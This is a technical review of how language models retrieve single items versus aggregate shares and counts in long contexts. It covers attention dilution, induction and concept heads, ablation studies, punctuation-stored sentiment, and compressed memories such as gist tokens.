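### Why similar text does more harm than long text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether context length itself causes recall to fail. Each context contained one target sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The rest of the context was either neutral filler, such as random words, or competing sentences of the same form. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, was right 96 to 100% of the time with neutral filler at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but only 11 to 21% of the time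 with competing sentences.

Much of that drop comes from contradictions in the context rather than forgetting. Liu drew the nouns at random from a list of 51, so a 32,000-token context also contained about 50 sentences that gave a different code for the river. The question then had no single right answer, and picking one of the river's codes at random would score about 2%. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens with no contradiction, the five models Liu tested scored 97 to 100%, even when the surrounding sentences had the same form as the target.

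Liu measured how much attention weight eight heads gave to the right sentence. This weight explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the drop in the models' confidence in the right code, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this drop stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A model can therefore still report an item when a head returns a fairly impure copy of it, but only up to a point. Liu did not change the attention weights directly, so this is a correlation.

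The softmax formula also suggests that the first few competitors do the most damage. One near-copy with the same score as the target cuts the target's weight from 1 to 1/2, and a second cuts it to 1/3, but the tenth only cuts it from 1/10 to 1/11. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) varied the proportion of misleading documents in contexts of fixed length and found that the first few did a disproportionate share of the harm.

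Text can be hard to search without being misleading. In *Dense Contexts Are Hard Contexts*, Dettori, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied *lexical density*, the rate at which a text introduces distinct information. They gave open models with between 9 billion and 685 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) three *needle tests*, which ask for one fact hidden in a text, here about 12,000 tokens long. Models that were nearly perfect in sparse text scored below 60% in denser text. Scores generally recovered when the researchers lowered the density within a test and kept everything else the same. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that, at a fixed length, a 7-billion-parameter model did worse as distractors became denser.

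The hotel manager's file is dense in this sense, since every review adds its own room, guest and complaint. It is also full of near-copies, because many guests complain about the same things. Finding one item in its 8,000 tokens could be harder than finding one in a much longer collection of essays.

### From one document to a blend of the wrong ones

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured what replaces a lost item inside a model. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and give the four-digit code of the one that answers a question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. On questions from MS MARCO, a standard web-search dataset, it identified the right document 95.8% of the time among 500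 documents and 0.2% among 10,000.

In the layer where BlockSearch determines the first digit, the right document's contribution to the attention output was 0.91 times the size of the whole output with 500 documents and 0.01 times with 10,000. The whole output shrank by only about 36%, so later layers still received a strong signal, but it was a blend of the wrong documents.

With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer gave the right document the highest score for 33% of questions, while the model named that document for 19%. With 10,000 documents, the figure for the heads fell to 8%, so the model was also failing to distinguish the right document from the others, which is a different problem from diluted attention.

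Larger collections also contain more documents that look right. Gollapudi and colleagues compared BlockSearch with a dense retriever, a program that turns each document into a single list of numbers and picks the document whose list is closest to the question's. The retriever does not divide attention among the documents, but its score still fell from 95.5% to 20.2% as the collection grew. Google's Gemini-3-flash fell similarly, from 95.0% to 16.2%, so its decline may be due more to the harder choice than to diluted attention. The gap between BlockSearch's 0.2% and the retriever's 20.2% is stronger evidence for dilution.

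The blend inside BlockSearch gives more weight to documents that resemble the question, so it is not a fair average of the collection. Gollapudi and colleagues did not ask for aggregates, so it is unknown whether the model could have used the blend to describe the collection.

### Making attention sharper

One remedy is to scale up the attention scores as the text grows. Scalable softmax multiplies every score by *s* log *N*, where *s* is a tuned constant. A target with a gap of *g* then has a weight of roughly 1/(1 + *N*^(1 − *sg*)), which does not shrink with length if *sg* is greater than 1. With 10,000 documents, this scaling raised BlockSearch's score from 0.2% to about 17%.

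Another is to have the model attend to fewer documents. Gollapudi and colleagues used the scores in a middle layer to shortlist 256 documents, and let the later layers attend only to those. This raised the score to 18.8%, and both changes together raised it to about 20%, matching the dense retriever. An *attention sink*, an extra slot that absorbs weight when nothing matches well, achieved only 2.5%. It shrinks the whole output but does not increase the right document's share.

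Veličković and colleagues instead sharpened the attention weights whenever they looked too spread out. This raised their one-head model's accuracy on sets of 16,384 items from 12.4% to 14.0%. They describe the method as ad hoc, and their proof still applies to it.

Changes that help a model find items could make its aggregate reports worse. A shortlist of 256 documents out of 10,000, chosen for relevance to a question, is a small and biased sample. Stretching the scores can also distort an average. If two reviews differ in score by 0.5, their weights normally differ by a factor of 1.6. With 10,000 items and BlockSearch's initial *s* of 0.43, the factor is about 7. A model could learn flatter scores to compensate, but neither group tested this.

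### Why an average gives a share but not a total

Suppose earlier layers have marked each review in one entry of a token's value vector, with 1 for negative and 0 for positive. A head that attends equally to all 100 marks outputs 0.70, the share of negative reviews, in a single step, and it could do the same for 10,000 reviews.

If the head does this when the manager's question arrives, it reads the marks of individual reviews, as the hidden-items explanation requires. But the model could also have averaged the marks already, at tokens near the end of the file. If the answer draws on those tokens, it fits the summary-route explanation.

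The method needs one mark per review, because a head that averages over every token gives long reviews more influence. If negative reviews averaged 90 tokens and positive ones 45, the negative share would come out as 82% instead of 70%.

An average of 0.70 is also the same whether 70 of 100 reviews were negative or 700 of 1,000. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by repeating a text. If the manager pastes the same file in twice, the number of negative reviews doubles but the average stays the same. A transformer layer with no information about position gives the same output for one copy as for two, so it cannot count. Yehudai and colleagues note that this problem does not affect proportions.

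Real models have information about position, and an attention head can recover a count by also attending to a fixed reference token. If *n* items and one reference token have equal scores, the items together receive *n*/(*n* + 1) of the weight. This rises from 0.833 to 0.857 between 5 and 6 items, but only from 0.9804 to 0.9808 between 50 and 51. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 0.9804 and 0.9808 round to the same value. The reference token's weight, 1/(*n* + 1), can distinguish larger counts because the format's values are closer together near zero, but neighbouring counts begin to round to the same value there too at around 180 items.

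Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, measured a similar effect in Gemma 7B. They compared the internal representations from which the model predicts the next token for a row of ones and for the same row with one more. The difference shrank as the rows grew, and was close to the limit of the number format's precision at about 50 digits. Rows of mixed digits stayed distinguishable at greater lengths. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart. Reviews are not identical, so their representations should merge only at much greater lengths, if at all.

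Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, then a leading model, to count the ones in a sequence. When there were about 100 or more, it often answered "100", which is consistent with a rough estimate rounded to a familiar number.

### How large a model has to be to count

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can, in principle, count and express even complicated relations between counts. The proof shows that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them or that a model of ordinary size can hold them.

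Yehudai and colleagues analysed two ways to count how often a given token appears. In one, each token in the vocabulary has its own entry in the list of numbers that represents it, so averaging the lists with equal weights produces a histogram of the text. This requires lists with at least as many entries as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Language models have far more tokens than entries, so the lists for different tokens overlap. When the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the list, the error on some texts of length *n* grows at least as fast as √*n*.

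In the other method, the token attends only to copies of itself. If there are *c* copies, each receives a weight of 1/*c*, and the *feed-forward network* (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) converts 1/*c* into *c*. Since 1/50 and 1/51 are almost the same, an exact conversion requires a network whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text.

If a model has already classified each review, counting the negative ones should be easier than counting how often a word appears, because the reviews fall into only two categories. When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count symbols, errors grew with the number of different symbols until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Existing language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters also made larger errors as sequences grew longer.

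Comparing two counts is easier than finding either one. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) describes constructions that store a count at position *i* as a fraction, count/(*i* + 1). At any one position both fractions have the same denominator, so the model can tell whether complaints about noise outnumber complaints about staff without working out either total. Close counts are still hard to compare, because a lead of one complaint becomes a smaller fraction as the file grows. Yehudai and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer needs capacity proportional to the text length or the vocabulary size, whichever is smaller, to find how often the most common token occurs. Their proof relies on distinguishing a text with no repeated token from one with a single repeat, which is much harder than detecting a majority of 70 to 30.

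A model that counts in writing is not limited by its number of layers. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that this makes counting exact under ideal assumptions. In practice, when Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 count in writing, it added tokens that were not in the sequence, and its errors still grew steeply with length.

### How items, shares and totals should change with length

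The arithmetic implies that a longer context should affect reports of single items, averages and counts differently. Suppose an attention head scores the review it should retrieve 5 points higher than each of the others. That review gets 60% of the attention weight among 100 reviews but only 1.5% among 10,000.

Another head might average the marks unevenly, with scores that vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. If 70% of the reviews are negative, its estimate is typically off by about 6 percentage points for 100 reviews and 0.6 points for 10,000, because the random differences in weight increasingly cancel out. Approximate shares should therefore remain available in contexts where single items are lost, and may even become more accurate.

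That holds only if the unevenness is unrelated to the answer. If negative reviews scored 0.5 higher than positive ones, perhaps because angry language attracts attention, the head would output 79% at any length.

Exact totals, like single items, should become less reliable as the file gets longer. If the model multiplies its estimated share by the number of reviews, an error of 6 percentage points in 100 reviews puts the total off by 6, while an error of 0.6 points in 10,000 reviews puts it off by 60. A model could therefore give a more accurate percentage but a less accurate count for the longer file.

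## Separate circuits for copying words and carrying meaning

An attention head can fetch one item or average many, depending on its attention scores. Heads in trained models tend to specialise, and researchers can test what a head does by disabling it or by transplanting its output from one prompt into another. These experiments show that some models use different heads to copy the wording of a text and to carry its meaning.

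### How induction heads copy text

Suppose the model is quoting a review and has just written "a green". To continue correctly, it has to find the earlier "green" and copy the word after it, "umbrella". Two attention heads can do this. A *previous-token head* adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation, so the representation of "umbrella" includes the fact that it followed "green". When "green" comes up again, an *induction head* in a later layer gives a high weight to "umbrella", which makes the model more likely to write it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by how they continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again. They don't depend on what the tokens mean, so they can copy random strings.

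A single matching token does not determine what to copy when it appears in several places. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with random text containing five three-token sequences that shared a middle token. Given the first two tokens of one sequence, a model had to predict the third. When the heads with the highest induction scores were disabled, models often spread their predictions over the endings of several sequences. In a simpler copying test on four transformers, disabling these heads did more harm than disabling the same number of random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the probabilities were tiny and the largest difference was 0.02 percentage points. Mamba, a model without attention heads, also tended to copy in this way, so models can do this without induction heads.

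### Finding the heads that copy whole words

Some psychologists describe two routes in human reading, one that turns letters into sounds and one that goes straight from a written word to its meaning. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar division in language models.

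The researchers started with a two-line prompt. The first line is a run of random tokens followed by a real word or name, such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The second line repeats the random tokens and then gives "w", so a model can use the first line to predict "ax". They also made a spoiled prompt by replacing the whole first line with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy.

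They then ran the model on the spoiled prompt, but at the last random token before "w" they replaced one head's output with its output from the intact prompt. A head that copies one token at a time would contribute only "w" at that position. If the transplant makes the model more likely to write "ax" after "w", the head's output must contain information about more than the next token. The head's *concept-copying score* is the average of this increase over 1,024 words and names:

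increase = P("ax") with the transplanted output − P("ax") without it

For the *token-copying score*, Feucht and colleagues put random tokens in place of the word and measured the increase for the very next token.

A head that copies several tokens in a row, whether or not they form a word, could also get a high concept-copying score. But the largest increases were at most a third as large when the researchers measured the same next-but-one effect on random tokens. Single heads had little effect in either case. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the correct token by only 0.0011, and the second strongest by about a tenth of that. The scores are therefore more useful for finding candidate heads than for showing which heads a model depends on.

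The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token to write. Its concept heads attend to "ane", the first token at which the model has read the whole word. A few heads attend to both the next token and the end of the word.

### Disabling each kind of head

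Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt contained a numbered list of ten words and a second list with the first nine counterparts filled in, and the model had to supply the tenth. Depending on the task, the counterpart was an English translation, a synonym, an antonym, a capitalised version or an exact copy. In a nonsense version, the model had to copy random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts. To disable a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output on ordinary documents.

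In Llama-2-7B the results were:

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Survives |
| Translate, or give a synonym or antonym | Survives | Accuracy falls |
| Copy or capitalise English words | Survives | Survives |

This is a crossover, so general damage cannot explain it. Copying English words survives both ablations because either kind of head can do it.

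Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, although disabling concept heads in OLMo-2-7B also hurt nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling token heads also hurt performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. The separation was also weaker in Llama-2-7B for single-token words, where copying the next token is nearly the same as copying the word.

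Disabling 32 token heads in Llama-2-7B, about 3% of its heads, made it paraphrase a sentence it was asked to copy, about rereading one's comments on a poet's lines. The intact model copied the sentence exactly. The altered model turned "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times" and left out that the rereading was "not without pleasure". OLMo-2-7B, also with 32 heads disabled, wrote that the narrator had reread the lines rather than the comments. Pythia added that the narrator agreed with the comments, but with only 16 heads disabled it stayed close to the original. These are single examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether.

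The paraphrases resemble what people produce when they remember the gist of a sentence but not its wording. But the sentence was still in the model's context, and the researchers had disabled only the heads that retrieve its wording. A model altered this way might be unable to quote review 43 but still report that it was a complaint about cold soup, in which case it would still be recalling a single review.

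Feucht and colleagues also tested what concept heads transfer. They took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to write "child" in Chinese, so the heads had carried the meaning without the language. A follow-up paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), used the weights of these heads to filter the model's internal representations of words. On analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, the filtered representations gave the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unfiltered ones. Filtering with the weights of token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as turning "code" into "coding".

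### Sentiment collected at commas and full stops

A word's meaning tends to be available at its last token. If the meaning of a clause or a review were also available at its end, a model could get a review's sentiment from one position instead of from every word.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They identified a *sentiment direction*, a weighted combination of the numbers in a token's representation that separates positive from negative text. They then gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous.

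Some heads attended mainly to the comma after the relevant clause ("John hates parties,") and passed information to the later mention of John's name. To measure how much the commas mattered, the researchers replaced what these heads read from the clauses with the equivalent from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing both the words and the commas weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 75%, compared with 38% for the words alone and 37% for the commas alone.

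The punctuation mattered more when the question came later. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the words before them when the question came right after the clauses, and 1.15 times when 22 tokens of irrelevant text came between. This could matter in long contexts, although 22 tokens is a small fraction of the hotel manager's 8,000.

Tigges and colleagues also tested one-sentence film reviews. They selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced it to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so this was a loss of 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy. Replacing the commas' entire representations with an average lowered it by 19 points, so nearly all of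 what the commas contributed to this task was sentiment. Removing random directions from every token changed accuracy by less than 1%.

The model therefore uses sentiment information stored at commas, but it still classified 82% of the reviews correctly without that information. Each test concerned the sentiment of one clause or sentence, not the balance of sentiment across many reviews.

### Later evidence on punctuation

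A model's representation of punctuation can also contain the items themselves. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program to reconstruct the text before a full stop from the full stop's internal representation in seven language models. The program typically recovered more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns exactly, including the order. It recovered every simple sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet", and usually over half of the more complex ones.

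So finding sentiment at a full stop does not prove that the model has discarded the words and kept a summary. But a review is much longer than these lists. Five nouns from the vocabulary of 300 amount to about 41 bits of information, which is little for a representation of at least 1,600 numbers. McCoy and colleagues' result does not show whether the representation at a full stop could hold a 60-word review, or whether the language models use what the program extracted.

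In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) also reconstructed earlier text from single tokens. This was easiest from punctuation and words like "the", and hardest from nouns. Deleting punctuation from the input lowered four models' scores on a test of facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens, for example from 42.0% to 37.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers take the drop as a sign that such tokens hold context. However, text without punctuation is also harder to parse and unlike most of the models' training data, so the drop doesn't show what the punctuation stored.

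Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) argue in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* that the pattern is not general. They trained three models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, one layer at a time, they either set the representations of full stops and question marks to zero or kept only those representations and set the rest to zero. In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of 12 layers. This was true in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in none of the layers in a Gemma model.

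Even the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence about full stops than it appears. The prompts end in a question mark, and a model of this type normally forms its answer at the last token, so the question mark has to matter in late layers. In the first five layers, full stops were necessary but not sufficient. Chauhan and colleagues' transplants are better evidence. When they replaced the full stop after one statement with the full stop after another, the DeepSeek model answered according to the second statement about 60% of the time in one layer and about 20% in the others. The transplants had almost no effect on Gemma.

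### Heads that carry a task

Answering the hotel manager's question requires combining information from many items. Models also combine several items when they infer a task from examples, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The answer, Cairo, is not in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads that help a model infer a task from examples, now known as *function-vector heads*. They attend most strongly to the answers in the examples, such as Athens and Beijing when the task is to name a country's capital. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert the average into prompts whose examples have scrambled answers. If the model gives correct answers again, the head's output must contain information about the task.

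In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both roles, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But heads that scored high for one role also tended to score fairly high for the other. So when Yin and Steinhardt disabled one kind, they left the top 2% of the other kind intact.

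With that precaution, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters hurt performance on few-example tasks about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads hurt it substantially. Another common measure is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected this measure more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Earlier claims that induction heads drive learning from examples in general had relied on this measure, which largely reflects copying.

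The two abilities also seem partly independent during training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for predicting tokens that induction heads could copy. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, but on 34 tasks that require new answers it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. However, in the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads.

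It did much worse than the ordinary model on three sentence-level tasks, scoring 9.4% against 39.2%. Some of the ordinary model's advantage came from copying answers that appeared in the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that had the same answer as the test question, the ordinary model fell to 4.7% and the other model scored 18.1%.

Function-vector heads are also distinct from concept heads, though not completely. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted function-vector heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, Llama-2-7B still translated the same word, but into English instead of Russian. However, in both Llama models, the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head.

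### How information from several examples comes together

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how Gemma-2 2B combines information from three or ten examples. In the lower layers, each example's representation picks up information from earlier examples. In the higher layers, attention heads collect the results at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

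The researchers then replaced the information passed along this last step. Accuracy held up when the replacement came from other correct examples, such as different countries with their capitals, but the model failed on four of the five tasks when it came from mismatched pairs, such as France with London. So the information that affected the answer was about the task, not particular words. The separators within and between examples made little difference here, unlike the punctuation in the sentiment experiments.

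Bakalova and colleagues also gave the model ten examples of verbs turned into the past tense. In seven of them the two forms were identical, as with "put", so those examples fit a copying task equally well. The full model still scored 95%, but a version in which examples could not exchange information before the final step scored 56%. Cutting off the separators in this harder test reduced accuracy to 85%.

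This is the closest of these experiments to an aggregate report, but a model could infer a rule such as "give the capital" from one or two examples, because the rule holds for all of them. Even in the ambiguous prompts, a single pair like "go, went" is enough to rule out copying. If 70% of a set of reviews are negative, no single review shows this, and a model that reads only a few will often get the share wrong.

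### What an ablation would have to show

These experiments found heads that carry the meaning of individual words, but none tested whether a model could report what share of many items had some property, so they leave open whether separate heads carry that kind of information.

A convincing test would add ablation to the earlier test with sets of 100 reviews and have the model answer without written reasoning. Suppose disabling one group of heads cuts the number of reviews the model can classify correctly from 60 to 9, even with cues and multiple-choice questions. If its estimates of the share are still typically off by only 5 points, they are too accurate to come from those nine reviews alone. Disabling another group should then make the estimates stop following the true share, while the model quotes reviews as well as before.

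Disabling function-vector heads could produce a misleading version of this second result, because the model might fail to identify the task and give poor estimates even if it still had the information. A tester could check for this by adding a line to the file that gives the hotel's occupancy as 64% and then asking the model for the occupancy. The tester should also compare each ablation with disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers, and choose the target heads using files that are not used for testing.

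Such a crossover would rule out that the model estimates the share from a few accessible reviews, but the model might still compute it from reviews it cannot report. To test for a stored summary, a researcher could add a neutral sentence after the last review and block all later tokens from attending to the reviews. If the model can still give the share but can no longer answer questions about single reviews, the added sentence contains a summary. The questions about single reviews are necessary because McCoy and colleagues found that punctuation can store a list of items word for word.

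The researcher could then remove the block and replace the internal record of that sentence with one from a file where 30% of reviews are negative. If the model relies on the stored summary, its estimate should move from about 70% towards 30%, and its quotations should still come from the original file.

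## Memory that is compressed: what survives and what is lost

Disabling attention heads leaves the text in the model's record, but a compressed memory may no longer contain the text. Such a memory could lose nearly every item and still keep a summary.

Suppose a context contains 1,000 random ten-digit codes. Each code has 10¹⁰ possible values, so storing one takes log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33.2 bits, and storing all 1,000 takes about 33,200 bits. The share of codes with some property, rounded to the nearest percent, has only 101 possible values, so storing it takes about 6.7 bits. A memory of 3,320 bits can easily hold the share, but it can't reliably reproduce more than about 100 of the codes, however it is designed.

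| What the memory holds about 1,000 items | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Every ten-digit code, in order | 33,200 |
| Whether each item is positive or negative | up to 1,000 |
| The exact number of negative items | 10 |
| The share of negative items, to the nearest percent | 7 |

Storing an exact total takes only about three bits more than storing a rounded percentage, so lack of storage space cannot explain why a model reports an accurate percentage but a wrong total.

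A small memory can keep a summary of the items, but it may not be the summary that someone later asks for. A model that keeps only a tally has to start it before the items arrive, so when the question comes at the end, the model must already have the right tally. Tallies for 1,000 different properties would take about 6,700 bits, and a memory that could give the share of items with any property at all would have to store the items themselves.

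The memory of a real model also has far more room than the text requires. *AnchorKV* (Khalaf, Shamshoum et al., 2026) reports that the key-value cache of Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 GiB for a context of 128K (about 131,000) tokens. That is about a million bits per token, while a token from Llama's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. Even a cache a twentieth of the size has over 50,000 bits per token. When a model with a cache compressed this much loses items, the cause is probably how it uses the space rather than a lack of space.

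### Recurrent networks and the gist of a word list

A *recurrent network* reads one token at a time and updates its *state*, a fixed-length list of numbers. It does not keep the tokens, so anything it later reports about them has to come from the state. The best-known design before transformers, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), learns what to add to its state and what to erase.

Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, compared an LSTM with several transformers. Each model read a short story in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. The second list contained the same nouns in the same order, the same nouns in a new order, or different nouns. The researchers measured each noun's *surprisal*, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, and left out the first noun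 of each list:

repeat surprisal = (mean surprisal on the second list / mean surprisal on the first list) × 100

A low figure means that the model expected the nouns it had already read. For lists of ten nouns the medians were:

| Model | Same list | Reordered list | Different nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| 12-layer transformer trained on Wikitext-103 | 88% | 92% | 99% |

If a noun had a surprisal of 12 bits the first time it appeared, its probability was about 1 in 4,000. When the noun is repeated, its probability rises to 85% if its surprisal falls to 2% of the first value, but only to about 1 in 1,500 if its surprisal falls to 88%. GPT-2's retrieval barely changed as the list grew from three to ten nouns, or as the text in between grew from 26 to 435 tokens.

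The LSTM retrieved only nouns near the start of the list, and only when little text came between the list and the point of retrieval. The order of the nouns did not affect retrieval, but it improved when the nouns were related in meaning, as in "robin, sparrow, heron". Armeni and colleagues concluded that the LSTM kept a quickly fading "semantic gist" of the list.

That would be a summary that remains after the items are lost, but the evidence for it is indirect. A state that had recorded "birds" would make every bird more likely, including birds that Mary never wrote down. The researchers could have tested this with a second list of different birds, but when the first list contained related nouns, they drew the different nouns from another category. Weak traces of the nouns themselves could also explain the results, because a damaged memory for items can look much like a gist in this test.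 When the researchers shuffled the weights behind GPT-2's keys and queries, its repeat surprisal for ten related nouns rose from 3% to 90%, and the order stopped mattering.

The amount of training also affects retrieval. The LSTM learned from Wikitext-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and the transformer that learned from the same text was also poor at retrieval. A follow-up study, *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak, 2024), tracked the ability in the Pythia transformers, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It began to develop after about a billion tokens of training and, in the larger models, levelled off at about four billion. Around that transition the models retrieved concrete nouns better than abstract ones, but by the end of training this difference had almost disappeared in most of them. A word's meaning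 can therefore affect retrieval while the skill is still developing, and the LSTM's advantage with related nouns may be a sign that its retrieval was also still developing.

The LSTM's state was large enough to store the nouns exactly. Ten nouns from its vocabulary of 267,735 words take about 180 bits, and the state contained thousands of numbers. But the follow-up study included no recurrent models, so it does not show whether an LSTM would learn exact retrieval from more text.

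Newer recurrent designs have larger states. *State-space models* such as Mamba update theirs with simpler rules that make training faster. *Test-time-training* models use the weights of a small network as the state and adjust them while reading. *Hybrid* models combine recurrent layers with some attention layers, and they are not limited by a fixed state if the attention layers keep a record of every token. A state of a million 16-bit numbers could in principle hold about 480,000 ten-digit codes, so here too the limit in ordinary contexts is more likely to be what the model learns to store. In copying experiments by Bajaj and colleagues, Mamba tended to continue repeated sequences as transformers do, which shows that such a model can learn to store some exact wording.

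### Gist tokens

Transformers can also learn to compress what they read. A *gist token* is an extra token whose record stands in for a stretch of text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, divided texts into segments of 2,048 tokens. For fourfold compression, they inserted 512 gist tokens at regular intervals in each segment. Once the model had read the segment, it kept the records of the gist tokens and discarded the rest. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on three billion tokens to work this way and tested it on contexts of up to 16,000 tokens:

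| Task | Full cache | 4× smaller | 8× smaller | 16× smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall planted items | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 |
| Rank passages by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Classify sentences after many labelled examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 49.3 |
| Answer questions about a long document | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| Summarise | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 |

At fourfold compression, recall fell by 57% and the summarisation score by only 12%. Deng and colleagues say that compression has little effect when the information needed is "somewhat fuzzy". The smaller drop suggests that gist survives the loss of detail but doesn't establish it, because they scored the summaries with ROUGE. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, and a summary can share many of them without being accurate.

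Their other results suggest that the score stops tracking content once it is low. They also tested a recurrent version, which places the gist tokens at the end of each segment and passes on only their final-layer representations. At eightfold compression this version did worse than the main one on all six other groups of tasks, yet its summaries scored higher, at 17.7 against 16.7. With Qwen2-7B as the base model, fourfold compression in the recurrent version cut recall from 81.8 to 12.1, while the summarisation score went from 19.0 to 19.3. At 32-fold compression the summaries still scored 18.5. (The Qwen figures for eightfold and sixteenfold compression exactly repeat those for Llama, which is probably a copying error.)

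Qwen's summaries were probably so poor even with the full text that compression could lower their score only slightly. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. This explanation is more likely than the recurrent memory having preserved everything Qwen needed to summarise a document while losing most of the planted items. The Qwen result therefore shows only that the score was insensitive to compression.

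The classification task gives better evidence that something other than exact wording survived. The model reads many labelled sentences and must label a new one. The researchers counted only correct labels, and most of the datasets had dozens of categories, so guessing would score very low. At eightfold compression the model still did better than with the full cache, although it recalled only 27% of the planted items. But a model can label a sentence by finding a few similar examples, so this shows that the meaning of individual items survived, not that the model kept a summary of all of them. The model did much worse at ranking passages, which requires a judgement about every one.

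To find out what the gist tokens contained, Deng and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct the text that each one replaced. With a full 8-billion-parameter model as the decoder, the results were:

| Tokens replaced by one gist token | Tokens correctly reconstructed | Correct tokens per gist token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.3% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 39.9% | 3.2 |
| 16 | 19.3% | 3.1 |
| 32 | 10.0% | 3.2 |

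The last column is the product of the other two. A gist token yielded about three correct tokens however many it replaced. The record of one gist token in this model has room for tens of thousands of tokens, so this apparent limit isn't physical. When the researchers also trained the model to reconstruct the original text, recall at fourfold compression rose from 40.6 to 62.0 with the same number of gist tokens, and the summarisation score rose from 21.0 to 22.3.

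*Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025) reports an even clearer case of unused space. Gemma 2 2B was given as many gist tokens as there were tokens in the text, so it only had to copy. On two of five sets of reading questions, it did little better than with no text. Averaging the model's internal records of neighbouring tokens, with no learned summary, worked better on most sets.

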